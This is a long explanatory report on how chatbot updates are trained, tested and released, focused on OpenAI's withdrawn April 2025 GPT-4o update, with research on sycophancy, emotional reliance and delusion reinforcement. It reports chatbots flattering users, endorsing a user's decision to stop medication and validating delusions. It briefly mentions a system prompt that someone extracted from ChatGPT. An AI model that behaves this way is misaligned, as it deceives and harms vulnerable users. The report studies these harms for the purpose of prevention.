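# Deciding when a chatbot update is safe to release: psychological side effects, staged rollouts and monitoring

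## How chatbot updates are made, and what can go wrong for users

A consumer chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a conversation. Companies keep updating these models after launch, releasing a new version every few weeks or months that should be more accurate or more agreeable to talk to. Most people get the new version automatically because it arrives in the default model, the one they use unless they choose another. The default model therefore reaches the most users.

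Most users like most updates, but in a small share of people a change in the chatbot's manner can feed a delusion, deepen a dependence or worsen suicidal thinking. These are psychological side effects, meaning unintended harms to a user's mental state or relationships from ordinary use of a chatbot. Ordinary use, such as asking for advice, excludes deliberate misuse. The company has to decide whether to release each update and, afterwards, whether to leave it in place.

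### Training a new version

An update seldom starts from scratch. The first stage, pre-training on general text, produces a base model that can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Engineers turn the base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training, which they can repeat as often as they like. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the second *International AI Safety Report* that capability gains increasingly come from post-training techniques.

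OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers first train the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models (supervised fine-tuning). They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to each prompt and a set of reward signals rates them. Software adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Repeating this over many prompts changes how the model tends to respond.

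A reward signal is a score for some quality of a response. Is it correct? Is it helpful, and safe? Does it follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave? Do users like it? Since these scores can conflict, engineers give each a weight, and the weights help to determine what sort of character comes out. In the simplest form the total is a weighted sum:

total reward = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

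In a hypothetical example, a chatbot's replies are scored for soundness and for how much users like them. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for soundness and 0.5 for liking, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.95. If liking carries 20% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.67. At 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, by about 0.78 to 0.70. The order changes once liking carries more than 40%. A modest change of weights may therefore be enough to favor flattery, even if nobody at the company wants it. Something similar seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

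Changes that look harmless can also have side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found in 2026 that training models to be warm and empathetic, a plausible goal for an update, made them substantially more sycophantic. Engineers also often test many minor adjustments separately and then combine them in a single model, which may behave in ways that none of the adjustments produced alone.

### Changing behavior without retraining

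A company can also alter a chatbot in an afternoon by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), researchers wrote system prompts for four personas, all running on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini: objective, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and baseline. The objective persona had instructions to judge claims on their merits and to disagree where appropriate. The researchers checked the personas on published benchmarks before giving them to users.

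Memory can also change how a chatbot behaves. Many chatbots store details from earlier conversations and draw on them in later ones, so the same model can treat two users differently. OpenAI reported cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad increase. A release review that covers only retrained models will therefore miss changes that users may feel just as strongly.

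### The gates on the way to release

Names and details vary between companies, but a new version usually passes these stages in this order:

1. **Offline evaluation.** The company runs the new version on stored or simulated conversations, without live users, and compares the results with those of the version it would replace.
2. **Expert testing.** Specialists spend time talking with the new version and report whatever strikes them as wrong, a practice that OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks".
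3. **A/B test.** A small random group of users gets the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares how the two groups respond.
4. **Full release.** The new version becomes available to everyone, often through a staged rollout, in which growing shares of users receive it with a check before each increase.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff watch user feedback and measurements from real conversations, and if they find serious trouble they can return users to an earlier version, which is a rollback.

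The company decides which bad results at these gates are launch-blocking, meaning that they stop the release until somebody resolves them. It also decides what to measure. For its A/B tests, OpenAI listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. These all measure whether people like the new version and use it, so the results can look good even for users whom the chatbot is harming.

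### The main psychological side effects

**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to flatter, agree with or validate the user even when this goes against the facts or the user's interests. It is a behavior of the model, and the side effect is what it does to the person, but the behavior is much easier to observe. Suppose a woman writes that her manager corrected a figure in her report in front of colleagues, and asks whether she should resign tonight. Although the chatbot has only her account of one incident, it replies that she is showing rare self-respect and that her manager has obviously never valued her.

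That reply contains several behaviors, all of which researchers call sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviors by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. The numbers in brackets show how many papers dealt with each kind; a paper can count under several.

| What the model defers to | Openly | Through tone, framing or omission |
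|---|---|---|
| A factual claim or piece of reasoning | Gives up a correct answer for the user's error (44) | Carries on without correcting a false premise (11) |
| An opinion, preference or interpretation | Adopts or endorses the user's view (30) | Selects evidence, or leaves out alternatives, in the user's favor (16) |
| The user's ability or character | Praises the user or the user's work (12) | Shows deference or lowers its standards (1) |
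| The user's emotions | Endorses a feeling whether or not the situation warrants it (11) | Comforts the user and avoids unwelcome feedback (5) |

The chatbot openly praised the character of the woman with the resignation letter and endorsed her interpretation, but it did not mention what the manager might have meant. A test built on factual questions would detect none of this. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether a model gives in when a user disputes a factual answer, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing in personal advice. OpenAI reported that it had reduced sycophancy in GPT-5, its default model from August 2025, yet the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. Both findings can be true, so a claim that an update "reduces sycophancy" is not very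 informative until the company names the behavior and the test.

Experts also disagree about which behaviors are sycophantic. Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviors from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, individual experts' ratings differed widely. Open praise and validation of the user averaged 1.15, while subtler forms, conveyed through tone or softened feedback, averaged only 0.14, close to neutral. Deference to the user's opinions and claims scored about the same whether open or subtle. The gentle, uncritical comfort that a distressed person may receive is therefore among the behaviors that researchers have studied least and experts are least inclined to call sycophantic.

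**Emotional reliance** is unhealthy attachment to or dependence on a chatbot, at the expense of other people, obligations or wellbeing. Heavy use alone does not qualify. Suppose a man who has talked to a chatbot every night for a month mentions that he turned down a friend's invitation to stay in and chat. The chatbot answers that it is glad he did, and that here, at least, he never has to explain himself. Nothing in the reply is false or rude, but a better one would have been just as kind and asked whether he could still go.

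For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Some users wrote that they depended on the chatbot's validation and compared this to an addiction. In a keyword count, such concerns made up about 1.4% of the discussion, but this figure doesn't measure the share of users affected.

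**Reinforcement of delusions or mania** occurs when a chatbot strengthens a user's delusion (a fixed false belief that contrary evidence does not shift) or mania (a period of unusually high mood and energy, often with little sleep and an inflated sense of one's powers). For example, a user might write that the license plates on his street are spelling out a message for him. The chatbot asks which letters he has seen, offers to help decode them and remarks that few people would have noticed. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a similar example of a person who feels invincible after two nights without sleep and believes he can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might take this for play and subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. A novelist working on a character would welcome the same curiosity, which is partly why the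 failure is hard to remove through training.

**Poor handling of suicidal thoughts** covers failing to notice them, endorsing hopelessness or providing dangerous information. In August 2025 OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT to acknowledge the person's feelings, withhold self-harm instructions and point to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. It also used classifiers, automated systems that label messages or conversations, to block responses that broke these rules. Both defenses had known gaps. Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and the training could become less effective in long conversations. ChatGPT might name a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but violate the safeguards many messages later, a failure that a test ending after the first reply would miss.

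### Why the release decision is hard

Some of these harms take weeks of use to develop, and a company that updates its chatbot often may be reluctant to wait that long. In its first public statement on the April 2025 update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A trial of a few days, especially one with many new users, will capture relatively little of the long and habitual use in which dependence forms.

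Harmful chatbot behavior often feels good to the user at the time. Someone in a manic state may be delighted with a chatbot that shares their excitement, and give it a thumbs-up. Three quarters of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues agreed that users prefer sycophantic responses. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment in which most participants preferred the sycophantic chatbot because it made them feel understood, even as their satisfaction with real-world social contact fell. User approval is therefore weak evidence of safety, and in the worst case it rises with the harm. But removing the affirmation also has drawbacks. Noshin and colleagues found that people dealing with trauma or isolation often sought out affirming replies and drew support from them, while many others on the forum just found the flattery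 irritating.

A test can also miss a rare harm that would affect many people once an update is released to everyone. In early December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users. As an invented example, suppose that each week one user in 10,000 has a serious episode that the chatbot makes worse, and that an update doubles this rate. In a week-long A/B test with 20,000 people in each group, there would be, on average, two cases with the old version and four with the new. Even if the company recognized every case, chance alone could easily explain the difference. If the company released the update to everyone, it would harm an additional 120,000 people a week.

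The 1.2 billion figure is somewhat uncertain. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) pointed to a method that OpenAI's researchers described in 2025. It counts separate logins and, for visitors without an account, browser cookies, so one person may be counted several times. It is unclear whether OpenAI still counts this way. Even if half of the total were duplicates, the update in the example would still harm 60,000 more people every week.

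## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It withdrew the version within days because it was far too sycophantic. In a post-mortem on May 2, OpenAI acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* gathered replies that users had reported. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication. In another, it told a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

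Outsiders know an unusual amount about how OpenAI came to release this version. The company's post-mortem covers the training, the tests and the decision. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on how clearly OpenAI's testers had identified the problem.

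### What went into the update

Engineers built many candidate versions, each with a slightly different training recipe, to improve the model's science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, work on memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI initially thought that each may have contributed to the model's sycophancy in combination with the others.

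The feedback change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people also give one to replies that merely please them. Until then, OpenAI's primary reward signal had limited sycophancy. The company believed that the update's combined changes had weakened that signal's influence.

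A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight, because training follows the total. In the earlier example of the weak business plan, the candid reply leads by 0.3 on soundness and trails by 0.45 on how much users like it. Keep the weight on soundness at 1. The flattering reply then wins once the weight on liking exceeds two-thirds, because 0.45 × 2/3 = 0.3. Now suppose that liking starts with a weight of 0.2 and that engineers make three changes, each of which pushes the model toward pleasing replies as much as another 0.2 of weight would:

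| Changes included | Effective weight on liking | Lead of the candid reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| Any one | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Any two | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| All three | 0.8 | −0.06 |

These figures are invented, and real changes wouldn't add up so neatly. Memory and fresh data can push a model in the same direction, though they aren't reward signals. But an engineer who tests each change separately will see the candid reply score higher every time. The reversal appears only in the combined model, and only on a test that measures flattery. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but didn't include a test for flattery.

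OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user preferences for some time, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day, and engineers trained the model on data distilled from their choices. Staff called this LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily with LUPO improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did much better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Engineers therefore kept using such signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that overusing them could make the model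 unsafe. If this account is right, the thumbs signal of April 2025 added to an existing pressure toward responses that users prefer.

### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI first narrowed the candidates to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then gave these to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. HH also did generally well in offline evaluations, including those of behavior.

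The objections came from Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which had spent time talking to HH for the "vibe check" and reported that it felt off. The team found that its replies did too much to keep the conversation going and validated users in exaggerated language. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so it was unlikely to be biased against a friendly chatbot.

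OpenAI had no sycophancy score that could have settled the matter. Its researchers were working on emotional reliance and on mirroring, a model's tendency to imitate the user, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company's Model Spec already barred the model from being sycophantic, but OpenAI did not check new versions against that rule. According to Fortune, the document stated that sycophancy "erodes trust" and that the assistant was there to help users, not to flatter them.

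OpenAI could learn little about psychological safety from the favorable results. The offline evaluations covered areas such as math, coding and general usefulness, and the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about high-stakes topics such as suicide and health, but a model can answer a direct question about suicide correctly and still congratulate someone on a reckless plan. HH could therefore be severely sycophantic despite its high safety score.

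User preference was also weak evidence because engineers had trained the model to score well on it. If training rewards replies that users like, a later test of whether users like the replies mostly confirms that the training worked. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told the Journal that with user preferences "you can stick it into your algorithm and max out the score". Choosing the winner from several candidates makes this worse. Five versions might give equally good advice and differ only in how much they flatter. If users enjoy flattery, the A/B test will favor the most flattering version, and the results will not show staff why it won.

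The higher rate of return was ambiguous too. OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. People often do return for that reason, but they also return because they depend on a chatbot or because it has persuaded them that they are on the verge of a great discovery. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms anyone, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more, but it does mean that a rise in daily use can't count as evidence of wellbeing.

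The A/B test was also unlikely to detect the harm directly. It covered a small number of users and produced only aggregate figures, and an average can improve while a few people get much worse.

Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI launched HH because the users who had tried it liked it. A week later, the company wrote, "Unfortunately, this was the wrong call."

### From launch to rollback

The rollout took two days. The following timeline draws on OpenAI's post-mortem, with details from the Times investigation and Fortune's reporting at the time.

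| Day in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | OpenAI starts the rollout. |
| Friday, April 25 | The rollout reaches everyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announces on X that the update has improved "both intelligence and personality". |
| Saturday, April 26 | Staff monitor early usage, user feedback and internal signals. Users are already complaining of absurd flattery. |
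| Sunday, April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the model isn't behaving as expected and decides to withdraw it. Late at night, engineers change the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday, April 28 | The full rollback begins. Teams meet in an improvised war room in San Francisco to find the cause. |
| Tuesday, April 29 | Altman writes that the rollback is complete for free users and that paid users should follow, "hopefully later today". OpenAI publishes its first explanation. |
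| Friday, May 2 | OpenAI publishes the longer post-mortem and confirms that ChatGPT is running the earlier version of GPT-4o. |

The Sunday-night patch limited the damage until the rollback, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, compared the prompts from before and after the patch, which another person had extracted from ChatGPT. The old prompt included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", while the new one included instructions to engage "warmly yet honestly" and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

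The fault was in the trained model. In the war room, OpenAI staff concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. Many readers could reasonably have blamed one bad sentence in the system message, both because of the comparison and because Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had written that the original message had unintended effects and that the company had found an "antidote". OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe was not the cause and that the patch was a stopgap during the rollback.

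HH's flattery was so crude that users quickly noticed it and complained. One user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. People who believe such praise probably won't complain, so a subtler version might have stayed in place much longer. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's investigations team was then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

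Automated monitoring works better when a fault produces something that existing filters flag. In June 2025, OpenAI rolled back a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. The update was meant to improve response length, but monitoring tools had detected an increase in content flags.

### The version that came back

The rollback returned users to a version from late March that staff called GG. It appears to be the update that OpenAI announced in a single tweet on March 27. OpenAI promised that it would handle detailed instructions and coding problems better, have improved intuition and use fewer emojis. Willison noted at the time that it had just reached second place on LM Arena. OpenAI said the restored version had "more balanced" responses.

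GG was also sycophantic. Altman acknowledged on X that more than one recent update had made the chatbot annoyingly sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back to an older version would have lost gains in math, science and coding. GG became the default again for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

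Signs of trouble appeared before HH existed. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. It isn't clear from the emails which version was responsible, but they make it unlikely that the trouble began with the April update.

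Companies normally compare a new version with the one it replaces, so they can miss a problem that grows a little with each update. If GG was already too flattering, a somewhat worse HH could pass as a small change, and GG could look balanced next to HH. Going back one version removes only the latest increase. To find out whether GG was acceptable, OpenAI would have needed a fixed standard for sycophancy or a comparison with much older versions.

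### A missing test, or too much faith in usage figures?

OpenAI's post-mortem mostly describes a gap in measurement. The company's evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, and its A/B tests lacked the right signals. According to the Times, OpenAI's main conclusion was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests, which it had already begun working on. Outsiders were surprised that it had none. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and a researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have had such tests, but he said this was only part of the explanation and asked what the tests would have shown.

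Others blame the decision itself. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The Times account supports this view. By April 2025, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and the reporters write that performance metrics "won out over vibes" in the decision. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to daily user numbers on internal dashboards, and managers praised it in company meetings. One person who worked on the model described the effect of training on user signals as a "wow" bump.

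Accounts differ on how clearly staff identified sycophancy before the launch. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag it. Some testers worried more about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model felt slightly off. A reasonable manager might have discounted such a vague warning. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss HH's sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had already identified the problem, and a test would mainly have measured its size. OpenAI had an interest in presenting the failure as a technical gap, and any interviewed employees who had opposed the launch had an interest in stressing their foresight. Both accounts may be true if the people who made the decision never heard the concern stated as clearly as it was on Slack.

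It is harder to explain the return to GG by a missing test. By then everyone at OpenAI knew about the problem, and Altman had said publicly that it affected more than one update. The company still chose to keep the newer version's abilities. It may have had good reasons, since an older model could have had other faults and the staff had little time. OpenAI did withdraw HH, which its A/B testers had preferred, after a single weekend, so it was evidently willing to give up a popular model once the criticism became loud enough.

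Without a sycophancy test, nobody could say how sycophantic HH was, but that doesn't explain why the company treated users' approval as a reason to go ahead without that figure. A sycophancy score would have strengthened the testers' case, but somebody would still have had to decide how much flattery was too much and whether to give up a rise in daily use to avoid it. Here the evidence favors Willison's explanation, at least in its modest form, that OpenAI trusted the numbers it had over judgments it could not quantify. This explanation doesn't assume that anyone knowingly traded users' mental health for growth.

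OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training so that user feedback does not have too much influence. But the pressure to use such feedback remains. In December 2025, as Google's Gemini gained ground, Altman told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company carefully balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

### What OpenAI promised

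In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company undertook to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight when it collects and uses feedback. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer models away from sycophancy, and to let users choose among several default personalities. The post-mortem three days later concentrated on how OpenAI would approve new versions:

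- **Approval of behavior.** OpenAI would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Hallucination (presenting invented information as fact), deception, unreliability and personality problems could all block a release.
- **Alpha testing.** In some cases, users who had volunteered would try a version and give direct feedback before launch.
- **Hands-on testing.** Spot checks and conversations with expert testers would count for more in the final decision.
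- **Better measurements.** The company would improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.
- **Checks against the Model Spec.** OpenAI would develop stronger tests of whether models follow its published principles in areas that it had not yet covered well.
- **Communication.** It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had expected the April update to be a fairly subtle one and had not announced it proactively.

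OpenAI's promise to let behavior problems block a launch went furthest, because it addressed the decision to release as well as the lack of a test. The company committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or qualitative signals, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It had released HH in those circumstances, and under the new rule Model Behavior's objection could have been enough to hold the update back. But OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or how strong an objection had to be, and both questions would matter for later releases.

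## Choosing which harms to measure

Before a company can block a launch over psychological harm, it has to decide what to count, because the term is too vague to measure. A usable measure is specific enough that two people who apply it to the same material get about the same number. Examples are the share of replies that encourage someone to stop taking medication and users' average score on a loneliness questionnaire.

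Take the man who turned down a friend's invitation so that he could stay in and chat. Staff could measure four things:

- **The model's replies.** The chatbot answers that it is glad he stayed in.
- **The user's messages.** He writes that nobody else understands him.
- **The user's behavior.** He comes back every night and stays for two hours.
- **The user's life.** Six months later he has lost touch with the friend and feels lonelier. In the worst case he ends up in hospital.

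Only the changes in the user's life are outcomes. The chatbot's replies, the user's messages and the hours he spends chatting are proxies for those changes, which are harder to observe.

Replies are the easiest to measure. A company can generate thousands overnight, before anyone uses the new version, and have another model grade them. Changes in a user's life happen outside the chat, often months later and for many reasons, and the company rarely learns of them. But these changes are the reason to measure anything, because a bad reply does no harm if the user laughs it off and carries on as planned.

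Proxies can also mislead. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (Noshin and Sultana, 2026) describes a case in which ChatGPT repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line to a Reddit user who was arguing with it about its factual errors. A company that counted crisis referrals as good care would have scored this conversation as a success. The researchers also estimated from keywords that delusion-related concerns made up about 2.56% of the forum discussion, but some of those posts were about a friend or a cousin.

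A proxy is worth using only if there is evidence that it changes with an outcome. Several recent experiments have tested parts of that link.

### One conversation with a flattering chatbot

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often replies from 11 leading models explicitly affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

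The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their conduct. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed these ratings.

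| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, friendly or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but still substantial for a single conversation. A friendly tone made no significant difference to either rating, so a company that measured only how warm its model sounds would have missed the problem. People who had received criticism were also more likely to apologize or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation).

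Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after one conversation and did not follow up to see who apologized. They also compared affirming replies with disapproving ones, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. The team had tried neutral replies, but participants often read them as approval. An update that makes a mildly flattering model somewhat more flattering would probably have a smaller effect than the study found.

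### Several weeks with a flattering or warm chatbot

Dependence and loneliness take longer to develop. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-week experiment in which researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical support could do damage.

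Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact, rating it 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of the neutral one. The gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. The researchers had planned to look at satisfaction, but not as a main outcome, so the finding needs repeating. They found no significant difference in intellectual humility, in how well participants felt other people understood them, or in time spent with others, so a company that tracked only social hours would not have detected an effect.

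Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested five versions of a model, ranging from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). They found a pattern in the model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship through humor, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience, and built the versions by adding or subtracting multiples of it. They assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

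In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. In contrast, a sign of attachment grew over the month: users of warm versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased with time. Most of these effects peaked at a moderate setting of +0.5. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to about +0.3, so a test that compared only the coldest and warmest versions could miss the most relevant range.

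The team also sorted participants by how their answers changed over the month. Overall, 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. To compare the risks, they calculated the number needed to harm, meaning how many people have to use a warm version instead of a cold one for one more person to show the pattern:

number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with warm version − risk with cold version)

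The difference was about 4.3 percentage points, or one additional person with the pattern for every 23 people. For warm versions combined with emotional topics, it was about 9 points, or one for every 11. The pattern comes from questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis, but a difference of this size would be a large effect for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Even so, four weeks of chatbot warmth had no detectable effect on mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health, which combines depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is good evidence against a substantial average effect over a month, but it can't exclude serious harm to a few people. If 2% of users got worse by one standard deviation and nobody else changed, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which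 is within that interval.

Small average effects can matter too. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve and 5% of users score above a level that doctors would find worrying. If an update raised everyone's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share above that level would grow to about 6.1%. The change would be too small for any one user to notice, but among 100 million users it would put about 1.1 million more people above that level.

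Other trials found no harm, or found benefits. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks ended up no lonelier than people who played word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming four weeks after the study. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, in which loneliness fell over a university semester in both groups but more steeply among those with the app. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as contact with a person did. A company should therefore measure possible benefits as well, since an update that makes a chatbot less warm could reduce them.

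### The OpenAI and MIT studies

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomized experiment that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires covered loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences.

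In the March 2025 version of the paper, the team reported that voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting. The differences were tiny, at 0.03 to 0.04 points for loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. The comparison is also doubtful because the engaging voice led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so holding time constant removes part of the voice's effect. In another version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they reported no significant effects of the experimental conditions. The safest conclusion is that the study could not reliably detect an effect of either voice or topic.

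Heavy use was more clearly linked to worse outcomes. The link appeared on all four questionnaires, even after the researchers adjusted for people's starting scores. But participants chose how long to chat, so the random assignment can't establish whether heavy use caused the worse outcomes. Participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, far less than people who talk to a chatbot for hours. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The study had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness over the month could have come from the holidays or the season.

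In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them. The classifiers checked for signs such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. The researchers compared a random sample of users of ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who ranked among the top 1,000 for voice messages on at least one day. They also surveyed 4,076 people from the two groups.

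The groups gave similar answers, though power users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. Even among about 6,000 power users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered some of them in more than half of their conversations. In a subset of about 400, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often. This suggests that the classifiers detect something real, but the survey answers and the classifiers are both proxies, so their agreement doesn't show whether anyone was worse off.

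The safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should remind people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company shelved the idea until reports of severe effects appeared months later. The criticism of the study was fair, but a break reminder is easy to add and remove, so it needs less evidence than a decision to withdraw a model.

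### Does heavy use make people lonely?

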